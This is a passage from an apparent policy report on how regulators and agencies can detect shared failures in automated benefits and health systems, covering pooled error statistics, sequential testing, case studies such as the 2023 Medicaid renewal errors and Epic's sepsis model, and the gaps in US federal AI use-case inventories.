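Even that comparison fails if an agency has become better at finding errors. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes an early test of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network in which US health plans and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention look for side effects. Researchers used old data to compare two types of whooping cough vaccine. The older type appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures, although earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because the health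 plans had improved their data collection. The expected result appeared only after the researchers controlled for that change. Similarly, an agency that starts checking refusals more carefully after it buys an AI system could wrongly blame the system for the additional errors it finds.

A slow decline is harder to notice than a sudden one. If errors rise from 2.0% to 2.5% over two years, an agency that compares each month with the one before will never see much difference, so it needs a fixed baseline. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk score that the Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide and found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019. It warned that health systems with more diverse patients or several kinds of record software might see more drift, and recommended monitoring each hospital separately.

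Agencies may also define "error" differently. One might count refusals reversed on appeal, another mistakes found in a quality review, and a third only overpayments. Analysts can still combine the changes in agencies' error rates if each agency keeps its definition constant, but an agency that counts only overpayments will record no rise when wrongful denials increase. If all thirty agencies had the update and ten of them counted only overpayments, the rise in the combined rate would shrink by a third and detection would take about two months instead of one.

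Pooling's most serious limit is that it cannot reveal wrongful refusals that nobody reviews. Automation can make this worse by removing a check that was part of ordinary work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find mistakes by comparing readings, but they can't do that when no radiologist has read the image. The article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images. Benefits agencies could recheck a random selection of refusals in the same way.

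Many organisations do not monitor their AI systems, even where the stakes are high. In 2024, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after installing it, and most of those that did had no continuous check for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

Outcomes can also arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that goes off when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5% from its baseline. With instant outcomes, the alarm went off shortly after the model began to deteriorate. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it never went off during the simulation. Monitoring the model's inputs instead produced sporadic alerts that were unrelated to the size of the actual drift. Pooling data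 from thirty agencies would not shorten the wait for an appeal that takes nine months to resolve.

Complaints usually come sooner than appeal decisions, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use them without knowing the true error rate. The method compares a group's share of complaints with its share of all users. If agencies on a new model handle a third of all claims but receive half of the complaints, their claimants are overrepresented by a factor of 1.5. Some of this may be because these claimants complain more readily. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful decision as the average claimant, the risk of harm at these agencies is still at least 1.2 times the average (1.5 ÷ 1.25).

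Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. One version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, in late March 2021. But the data included only myocarditis reports, so someone would first have had to suspect that side effect. The method also requires a known denominator for each group and an assumption about who files reports, which the reports alone cannot confirm.

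### False alarms from looking repeatedly

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test on a fixed date. The people running a pool that receives new counts every week will want to test them every week, and each test can produce an apparent rise by chance. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, repeated testing at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 14% after five tests and 32% after fifty. Weekly testing would therefore carry nearly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm in the first year. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that a false alarm is certain if the testing never stops.

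*Sequential testing* deals with this by limiting the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period and requiring stronger evidence at each test. In early versions, analysts had to choose in advance how large a rise to look for. Davis reports that the Vaccine Safety Datalink's system produced opposite results for the same vaccine, depending on whether the researchers had tested for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, then developed MaxSPRT, a method that estimates the size of the increase from the data.

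*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains how analysts decide when to raise an alarm. At each test, they find the increase that best fits the data so far and calculate how many times more probable the data would be with that increase than with none. They raise an alarm if the logarithm of this ratio passes a threshold. They set the threshold before monitoring starts, taking into account how many tests they plan to run.

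For simple counts with a known baseline, the logarithm is c × ln(c ÷ m) − (c − m), where c is the number of events observed and m is the number expected. In the food-aid example, the thirty agencies together expect 120 lost appeals a month and observe 150, which gives 3.47, so the data are about 32 times as probable with a 25% increase as with none. A single agency that expects four lost appeals and observes five gets 0.12, a ratio of about 1.1. It would need thirty months of the same results to match one month of pooled data.

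Testing many model versions at once creates a similar problem. If a pool tests forty versions at the 5% level, it can expect about two false alarms even when nothing is wrong. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of versions. With ten versions, the ten agencies in the earlier example would need about 23,400 reviews instead of 13,800, which would take 4.7 months instead of 2.8. This is still much less than the 7.7 months needed without labels. Dai and colleagues found that this correction delayed detection only slightly in their tests.

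Sequential methods also generally assume that old records do not change, but agencies revise theirs as appeals and audits finish. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example from vaccine monitoring. Four patients fall ill, and if the vaccine is harmless, each has a one-in-three chance of having fallen ill in the weeks just after the injection. If all four did, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is about 1.2%, low enough for an alarm. If a later correction shows that one fell ill outside that period, the probability rises to about 11% and the alarm was unjustified. Silva and Maro's solution is to decide in advance how many records might change and set the thresholds to allow for it. A pool that used first-level appeal decisions would need a similar allowance, because a higher tribunal might overturn some of them.

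### Counting errors and following people

Agencies can find a common cause without sharing people's names. Each agency could send one line a month for each model version, giving the number of decisions, the number it rechecked and the number it found to be wrong. The vaccine network used data almost as simple. Davis describes weekly files with only five to ten variables, such as how many people had received a vaccine and how many later had a particular illness, by age and sex. Identifying details stayed with each health plan. Davis argues that small files were easier for the health plans to send often, and warns against researchers' habit of asking for more.

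These counts would not be enough to identify the people whom every system fails. In the three-agency example, each agency would report 50,000 errors among a million people, whether the number of people failed by all three systems was 125 or 50,000. To tell the difference, someone has to match each person's records across agencies.

Bommasani and colleagues could do this for job applicants because pymetrics gave each applicant the same identification number across employers. A study of a single employer could not have established whether the people it rejected were also likely to be rejected elsewhere. Most of the 3.4 million applicants applied only once, so the evidence on repeated rejection came from the roughly half million who applied more than once. Linked benefits records would have the same limitation, since they would be informative only about people who deal with several agencies.

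Linking records is riskier for privacy than sharing counts, because a file that combines someone's income, health coverage and housing would do a lot of damage if it leaked. But the agencies may not need to link everyone's records to measure the overlap. The three agencies could link and recheck the cases of 1,000 randomly chosen people. They would expect to find about 50 whom all three had failed if the errors coincided completely, and probably none if the errors were independent. A sample that small would reveal a large overlap but identify only a few of the people affected, so the agencies would have to link many more records to find and compensate the rest.

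## How shared failures have been discovered in practice

The best-documented shared failure in US public benefits is from 2023, when 29 states learned that their automated Medicaid renewals did not follow federal rules. About 420,000 eligible people temporarily lost coverage as a result. The states used conventional software with rules written by people, not AI. But the episode is a fair test of how people find shared faults, because separate agencies ran the systems, a few contractors maintained many of them, and each state saw only its own cases.

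### The Medicaid renewal error

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people on Medicaid. States began removing people again in April 2023. The software that renews someone's coverage first checks data the state already holds, such as wage records. If these records show that the person still qualifies, the state must renew the coverage without asking them for anything. Otherwise the state sends a form, and people who do not return it lose coverage even if they are eligible.

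Children qualify at much higher family incomes than adults do. In most states the limit for adults was at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children was 255%, according to *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. Suppose a family of a mother and two children has an income at 180% of the poverty level. The state's data show that the children qualify, so it should renew the children's coverage and send a form for the mother alone. The faulty systems sent a form for the whole family, and if nobody returned it, all three lost coverage.

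The US Digital Service (USDS), a group of technologists in the federal government, found the fault. USDS's *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing their health coverage* says it had sent a small team to analyse the software and procedures that states used for renewals. USDS's *Individual/household determinations* says the team first identified the fault in several states' systems while giving technical help.

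On August 30, 2023, CMS ordered every state to test its renewal logic and report back by September 13. On September 21, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that 30 states (counting Washington, D.C.) had reported the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage.

The later figures of 29 states and 420,000 people come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Federal Oversight of State Eligibility Redeterminations Should Reflect Lessons Learned after COVID-19* (2024), one of the 29 states corrected the problem before anyone lost coverage. Fifteen states had to reinstate fewer than 5,000 people each, and two had to reinstate more than 50,000 each. CMS officials said everyone affected had their coverage back by January 2024.

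Finding most of the affected states took about three weeks once somebody knew what to look for. The fault was probably much older. *Breaking News* (2023), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, suggested that it had been causing wrongful terminations for a decade, although this was an inference from how often people had dropped out of Medicaid and come back.

The states had not noticed the problem because many thought they were following the rule. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not read the federal guidance as requiring a separate check for each person, so the state's programmers had built household checks. *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors* (Lieb, 2023) quotes West Virginia's Medicaid commissioner as saying, "It was never clear that this was against the rule." Nevada blamed "updated guidance" for what federal officials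 called a "glitch" (Mueller, *State, feds differ on explaining why 100,000 Nevadans lost Medicaid coverage*). The head of the state Medicaid directors' association said that some states had worked with CMS to certify their systems without hearing of any problem.

A state that tested its software against its own specification would therefore have found that it worked as intended. The termination records would not have helped much either, because they accurately showed that a family had failed to return a form.

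Any of these states could still have found the error using only its own records, by comparing how often children and adults passed the automatic check. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families pointed out that children should pass more often, so similar rates suggest a fault. It also urged CMS to make states report children and adults separately, which would have let CMS make the same comparison for the whole country.

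The states lacked an outsider who knew the rule and had seen several systems. A state that discovered the mistake by itself would have had little reason to suspect that 28 others had made it, and no authority to make them check.

The count also depends on what states reported about themselves. Texas and Florida both told CMS that they checked each person separately. But Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) reports that Texas was barely renewing anyone automatically, so getting this rule right protected few people there. According to GAO, CMS found after complaints from outside the government that other system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible Texans from coverage.

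### Shared code or a shared misreading

The household error was about as common in states that used Deloitte's eligibility software as it was elsewhere, which suggests that Deloitte's code was not the cause. National Health Law Program, EPIC and Upturn's *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024) names 20 states that used the software to determine Medicaid eligibility. Of these, 12 (60%) are among the 30 jurisdictions that Healthcare Dive lists as reporting the error. Among the other 30 states and Washington, D.C., 18 of 31 (58%) reported it.

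This comparison is rough. KFF Health News counted 25 states with Deloitte contracts, and if five more states belong in the first group, its share could be between 48% and 68%. Some of the other states may have shared a different contractor's code. Still, a fault that came mainly from Deloitte's code should have been much more common among Deloitte's customers.

Deloitte built Tennessee's system from Georgia's, including its basic rules engine. Georgia reported the household error, but Tennessee did not. Perhaps one of the states had changed that part of the code, or one of them assessed itself wrongly.

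A common misreading of the rule explains the pattern better. Sorting the records by supplier or software version would therefore have shown almost nothing here, although it would quickly expose a bad update.

CMS found other shared problems when it reviewed every state. According to GAO, 26 states did not run the automatic check for certain groups, such as people with disabilities, sometimes because those people's files were in older systems that could not connect to the necessary data. Nineteen did not accept renewal forms through every required channel. Correction has been slow. *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, 2024) set a deadline more than three years after the August 2023 letter.

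### Similar defects among one contractor's customers

The evidence for a shared source is stronger for some other defects in Deloitte's systems. Upturn, National Health Law Program and EPIC's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024) describes three problems that each appeared in two states. In Texas and Florida, systems miscalculated how long women kept their coverage after giving birth. In Texas and Colorado, they failed to recognise documents that people had uploaded. In Tennessee and Michigan, they overlooked people whose disability coverage depended on having previously received another federal benefit.

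These groups wanted regulators to act against Deloitte and chose their examples accordingly. A company with more than 20 state customers will have some similar bugs by coincidence, and states that change the same policy at about the same time may make similar mistakes. A Deloitte executive told KFF Health News that the groups' original complaint was "without merit".

Florida is the clearest example of how little other states can benefit when one state discovers a failure. Florida extended coverage after childbirth from two months to twelve in 2022. In April 2023, officials discovered that the system had reverted to two months for some mothers. A Deloitte manager testified that this was not a defect, but said that a separate fault had stopped some historical records from loading and may have caused mothers to lose coverage. Deloitte fixed that fault in November 2023, but the manager did not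 know how many cases it had affected.

Asked in court about the notices that Deloitte's systems produced in other states, the same manager replied, "I don't have information on what other Deloitte projects there are". He said his team shared general methods with other states, such as how to run projects and tests, but that nobody had asked it to compare their notices. In KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, another Deloitte executive says a change requested in one state "likely has absolutely nothing to do with another state", because each system is custom-built.

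That may often be true, but it is easy to check. Deloitte could have run a made-up case of a woman who had given birth six months earlier through every state's system, adjusting the expected answer to each state's rules. This would have required no claimants' data and would have shown whether any other state shared the problem in Texas and Florida.

Deloitte described the relationship between the systems differently in its sales material, where it told Michigan that the state would benefit from its work on similar systems in 31 other states, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Yet the mental health providers who warned Michigan in September 2024 that disabled people were ending up in the limited sexual-health programme had learned this from their own clients. The state changed its system in January 2025, but a spokesperson said this was "not to correct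 system errors". Disability lawyers in Michigan still hear from two or three people a month who have been refused coverage under a separate programme for disabled workers. Either a shared fault or a few careless decisions might produce about that many complaints in one office.

In Tennessee, it took a lawsuit to establish what was wrong with Deloitte's system, which went live in 2019. People who had lost coverage sued the state in 2020. The judge ruled for them in August 2024 and found "systemic errors" in how the system treated people with disabilities. The system had failed to load some Social Security data reliably, and the state did not correct one of the loading faults until April 2023. The lawsuit gave outsiders access to testimony and design documents they could not otherwise have seen, but it took four years and covered only one state.

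### A sepsis model used in many hospitals

A case from hospitals involves a predictive model and a much better measure of error. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals had switched it on before anyone outside Epic published a large test.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran that test at the University of Michigan's health system and reported it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

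The researchers also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. It did so 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. A gap that wide is easy to see in the records of one large hospital system, and this one had both the scores and the patients' diagnoses, so it didn't need to pool data with other hospitals.

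A separate study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), combined data from several health systems. As Covid-19 arrived, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not check which alerts were correct. Some of the increase may have been justified, since Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis. Michigan had already turned its alerts off in April 2020 because there were so many. One hospital could therefore notice the surge within weeks, and the pooled counts showed that it was happening at other hospitals too.

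Ross reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that Epic had since changed the model's definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before relying on it. Local training may make the model more accurate, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different version, so a test at Michigan would reveal less about the versions used elsewhere.

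### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received each week. Many people suddenly lost hours. Their calls reached Legal Aid of Arkansas, which in effect pooled the complaints. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer quoted earlier, could see there that clients who did not know one another had the same problem.

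The errors came out only after De Liban sued. Lecher reported in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) that the company that built the software had left out a part for diabetes, and that the code mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people. None of them could have found these errors from a letter saying their hours had changed.

The method came from interRAI, an international research network whose assessments other states also use. The two coding errors may have existed only in Arkansas, since they arose when a contractor turned the method into software. But a court order against one state does not require anyone to warn the others, so a state with a different contractor would have had to read about the case and then check its own code.

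### The cases compared

| Failure | Organisations affected | Who found it | Evidence | Time before discovery | Was pooling needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household checks in Medicaid renewals | 29 states | Federal technologists, then the states | Software and procedures in several states | Possibly a decade | No, but someone had to look across states |
| Disability coverage in Tennessee | One confirmed, similar reports in Michigan | Claimants and their lawyers | Case files and testimony | About a year to the lawsuit | Only to establish a shared cause |
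| Coverage after childbirth in Florida | One confirmed, similar error in Texas | State officials | Not reported | About a year at most | Only to establish a shared cause |
| Low accuracy of Epic's sepsis model | One health system tested, many customers | Hospital researchers | Scores and diagnoses | Years | No |
| Surge in Epic's sepsis alerts | 24 hospitals studied | Hospital staff and researchers | Daily counts of alerts | Weeks | Only to measure the spread |
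| Home-care cuts in Arkansas | One state | Legal aid lawyers | Clients' complaints and court evidence | Up to two years | No |

Nobody in these cases needed a pooled database to notice that something was wrong. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that separate adoption makes shared failures impossible to detect. The cases better support the weaker version, that it makes them difficult to detect, because one organisation's discovery rarely established who else had the problem. CMS found out quickly which states were affected because it could order all of them to check.

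None of the six cases involves generative AI. KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* reports that a small number of states have begun using AI to help review applications and renewals, so a shared failure involving AI is now possible in Medicaid. The federal team and De Liban's experts could read the code, but that would help much less with a language model, because its mistakes do not appear as a wrong line in a set of rules.

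### Failures that nobody found

The table can include only failures that somebody detected. Most of them were large, harmed people who had lawyers, or occurred where staff could compare a prediction with a diagnosis. The food-aid update that makes each agency lose ten families a month has none of these features, so the table would look the same even if ten such faults were active today.

For a similar reason, the table understates how long detection takes. A fault that began in 2015 and takes twenty years to find would not be in it yet. The cases also do not show that pooling data is generally unnecessary, because faults that only pooled data could reveal would go undetected wherever nobody pools data.

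CMS's review of Medicaid renewals is the nearest thing to an unbiased search, since it covered every state whether or not anyone had complained. GAO reports that CMS found compliance problems in almost all states, including some long-standing ones that its earlier oversight had missed. But the review covered one process in one programme at an unusually busy time, so it cannot show how often public software in general fails, let alone AI.

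Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method could work for software faults. Suppose two teams search the same agencies' systems independently. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. The estimate fails if both teams rely on the same kind of evidence. If both start from complaints, for example, they will find the same conspicuous faults, and their lists will overlap so much that almost nothing will seem left to find.

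## What agencies record about the AI they use

Anyone searching several agencies' systems for a shared fault first needs to know which agencies run which systems. For US federal agencies, the obvious source is the use case inventory. State and county agencies do not report to it, so none of the thirty food-aid agencies in the example would appear there.

### How a use reaches the inventory

Each agency's chief AI officer maintains the agency's AI inventory and must gather entries from its offices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists twenty everyday tasks that staff do with common commercial products, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code. An agency can confirm on one form that it uses AI for these tasks instead of describing each use. Any other use gets its own entry, whether it is in development, in testing, in operation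 or retired since the previous inventory. A high-impact use always needs its own entry, even if it relies on a common commercial product.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit AI inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most research. For 2025, agencies had until December 22 to send their inventories to OMB and until January 28, 2026 to publish them. They could withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but they could not withhold details to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. OMB then combined the public versions into one file, which it last updated on April 14, according to Government Executive.

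Because agencies inventory their AI yearly, an update can go unrecorded for months. If a supplier replaced a model in February 2026, agencies using that model would not have to report anything about the change until the next inventory. The last two inventories were due in December. OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories between deadlines.

### What an entry contains

An entry gives the name of the use, the agency and bureau, the stage of development, the purpose, the kind of output and the date the use began. It also names any supplier and describes the data behind the model. OMB does not ask for the base model or its version, although some agencies include them. FedScoop reported that NASA, for example, listed Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model for two of its chatbots.

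OMB also does not ask how many decisions a system handles or how often it is wrong. For a fully deployed high-impact use, the agency answers nine more questions about safeguards, including whether it has a process for monitoring the system. The agency answers that question by picking from a list and reports no monitoring results.

Suppose a federal benefits agency had installed the faulty update from the food-aid example. The agency's entry might list the company that sold the product, its use in reading pay slips, its 2024 launch and the fact that the agency monitors it. None of these details would change with the update. A researcher with every agency's entries could identify the company's customers but not which of them had the new model, and detection can take months longer when the model label is missing.

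The 2024 inventory linked AI uses to specific contracts and solicitations, according to *AI in Action*, a summary from the federal Chief Information Officers Council. The 2025 version lacks these links, which were useful because an outsider with a contract number can often find the supplier in public spending records even when the agency has left the supplier's name blank.

Agencies give the least detail about everyday products. The US International Trade Commission, a small agency that investigates trade disputes, found no uses that needed their own entries. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) is a table of eleven everyday tasks, nine of which list Microsoft's Copilot. The table gives the number of licences or users for each task as "1-100". This comes closer to measuring volume than anything in the individual entries, but it doesn't show how many decisions the AI was used for.

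Larger agencies use these products far more widely. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, an OMB deputy director, as saying more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A fault in a chatbot that tidies emails will rarely deprive anyone of benefits, so the short form is reasonable for most of these uses. The risk is that a caseworker starts using the chatbot to summarise claimants' files and nobody reclassifies the use.

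### How many uses agencies reported

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department account for almost three-quarters of the high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed the most uses, 447, but classed only two as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is based on OMB's file.

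Published accounts disagree about how much the total number of AI uses grew from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive reported a 105% increase and counted 56 agencies, while Brookings reported 69% and counted 41. Both use the same 2025 total, but the growth rates differ because Government Executive compared it with 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' figure matches a 2024 total of 2,133.

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives the larger number as of January 23, 2025, when OMB was still adding late submissions. The smaller number is therefore probably an earlier count, and 69% is the better estimate of growth in reported uses.

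The two counts of agencies probably measure different things. AI Analytics also found 41 agencies in OMB's file of individual uses. The other fifteen may be agencies like the International Trade Commission, which submitted a list of everyday tasks but had no individual uses to add.

Even 69% overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. Agencies also differ in what they count as one use. Brookings found that some listed statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once, while others did not list them.

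### Following a use from one year to the next

Every inventory entry is supposed to have an identifier that the agency never reuses, so that anyone can follow the system if its name changes. But OMB lets agencies remove the identifiers from their public inventories, and not every agency maintains them. OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left them out.

Brookings therefore had to match entries by agency and name, and matched just over 1,000 uses, about half of the 2024 total. Some of the rest were missing because the government shut down the US Agency for International Development, which had listed 137 uses, in 2025. Other agencies may have moved some of their uses to the list of everyday tasks. But an agency that retires a use must still list it the following year, so many of the missing entries were probably listed under a different name.

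The gap also affects the riskiest systems. In 2024, agencies labelled 351 uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the categories that "high-impact" replaced. Of those that Brookings could match, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status, which leaves about 144 that it could not match by name.

In more than half of the downgrades, agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies interpret this phrase differently, even within the same department. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used it to remove systems from the high-impact category, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on systems that it said were not the sole basis for action. Across the government, agencies reported 110 AI uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not.

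Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be "really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She considers it much easier to tell whether AI is involved in the decision at all. The food-aid product, for example, recommends approval or refusal, but a caseworker decides. Two federal agencies using the same product could therefore classify it differently, and only one would have to monitor it under OMB's policy.

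### Blank answers and missing inventories

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An entry counts towards this figure if one answer is missing, and an agency that leaves an answer blank may still have put that safeguard in place. Agencies also published their inventories in January, before OMB's April 3 deadline for putting the safeguards in place. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label.

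AI Analytics found that agencies reported an established monitoring process for 40 of the 445 high-impact uses and one in progress for another 87. They gave no answer for the other 318. Not all of these blanks are missing information, because the question applies only to deployed systems and some of these were not yet deployed.

Friedler also noticed that some agencies had disclosed more in 2024 than in 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has by far the most high-impact uses, described in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. Its 2025 inventory gave less detail, though the department may have kept the protections.

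GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirement had been in development since 2020. The SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, but did not report it because staff had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

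In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses but never published it. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the key decisions, and the staff responsible had left. The SBA agreed to write proper procedures, and a bill before the U.S. Congress would require it to do so.

The SBA is unusual in having published no inventory for so long, but other agencies' inventories have also been incomplete. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO told 15 to update theirs with required information. Anyone who used the inventories to find every agency using a faulty fraud tool would miss some and could not tell which.

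### What agencies have to monitor

The duty to monitor comes from OMB's 2025 policy, M-25-21. It replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10 that OMB issued under the Biden administration.

Both memos require agencies to test risky systems before deployment and keep checking them afterwards. M-24-10 was more specific about the checks, requiring a human review at least once a year, according to a fact sheet from HIMSS (2024), a health technology association. Under M-24-10, agencies also had to introduce new or updated features gradually where possible, to allow time to notice problems. Introducing the food-aid update on staggered dates would also have made it easier to identify as the cause of the extra denials.

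M-25-21 requires testing and "periodic human review", where feasible, and lets each agency decide how often. Langevin describes this as a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, continuous monitoring is one of the requirements that survived. The text of M-25-21 supports a position between the two, since it still calls for "ongoing monitoring" that can detect changes to a system but no longer sets a minimum frequency.

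An agency can waive some of these duties if its chief AI officer concludes in writing that a requirement would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Langevin considers this standard more permissive than the old one, while Brookings says that OMB kept the previous waiver process and added a duty to disclose waivers publicly. Disclosure helps anyone looking for unmonitored systems.

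Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in "scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. OMB sets no maximum size or length. The inventory lists 440 pilots, although many would not be high-impact and so would not need the exemption. Agencies do not have to answer, for any pilot, the questions about safeguards. A two-year, state-sized trial could therefore affect many people without appearing in the figures on missing safeguards.

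### The case for leaving agencies to decide

The Trump administration's main argument for the change is speed. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules. A slow approval process also harms claimants if the new system would have made fewer mistakes than the old one.

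Brookings gives an example of paperwork hindering monitoring. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs OMB's approval for some surveys of the public, and approval can take six to nine months. If an agency wanted to ask claimants whether a new system had misread their documents, the supplier could release its next model before the agency got permission.

Another argument for agency discretion is that oversight should suit each use of AI. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may learn within days that a diagnosis was wrong, while a benefits agency may not learn of a mistake until an appeal months later. A fixed yearly review would be too slow for the hospital and might come before the benefits agency has many outcomes to review. Under M-25-21, safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, and agencies may streamline approvals for closely related uses.

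Langevin expects agencies' use of this flexibility to depend on their resources rather than their missions. Some chief AI officers are career officials with technical staff, while others do the job on top of unrelated duties. The people most affected by a system may depend on an agency that has nobody to check the system.

Stricter rules might not have solved this. Langevin cites a 2023 study of the government's earlier AI policies that could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions required of agencies. Nearly half of agencies had not published AI inventories. The SBA missed its 2024 inventory under M-24-10, not M-25-21.

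Letting agencies decide how to monitor their AI also makes their results harder to combine, since one may review a sample of refusals every month and another may look only at complaints once every two years. OMB could ask every agency for the same few numbers and leave other monitoring decisions to the agencies.

### Could agencies find every use of Claude?

President Trump's order to remove Anthropic's products inadvertently tested how well agencies could trace a supplier. The order gave some agencies six months to phase the products out, according to Fortune (2026).

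Agencies could easily find their own Claude accounts, and HHS switched off staff access almost at once. Claude is harder to find inside another company's product. The Department of Veterans Affairs could find it in a cybersecurity tool because the department's inventory happened to name the model. If an inventory entry names only the product, the agency has to check its cloud records or ask the supplier, who may have to ask its own suppliers.

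HHS seems to have faced this problem. After switching off staff access, it told technology chiefs in its divisions to start planning in case they had to replace other systems. In an internal email that FedScoop obtained, the department said the planning should focus on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives". It probably would not have needed to ask if it already had a full list.

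FedScoop found some uses in the inventories, such as coding help at the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory and document summaries at Customs and Border Protection. The Treasury may have been allowed to leave out its engineers' use of Claude, because OMB lists writing code among the everyday tasks that need no separate entry.

Agencies that knew where they used Claude could replace it without much trouble. The Treasury said its engineers had moved easily to other companies' tools, and the State Department's chatbot already ran on several models. Neither example shows that the department had found every place it used Claude.

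The public record does not show whether any agency did. Five departments, including Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, did not answer FedScoop's questions about their plans. A court paused the order after less than a month, so most agencies never had to complete the search. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that in August 2026 a judge barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government. The Defense Department's own ban survived an appeal in September, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026). The department does not publish an inventory, so outsiders cannot compare what it removed with what it had listed.

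Tracing a fault would be harder than complying with this ban, which required an agency to know only whether a system used anything from Anthropic. To respond to a bad update, the agency would also need to know which version each system used and when that version changed.

### Britain and the European Union

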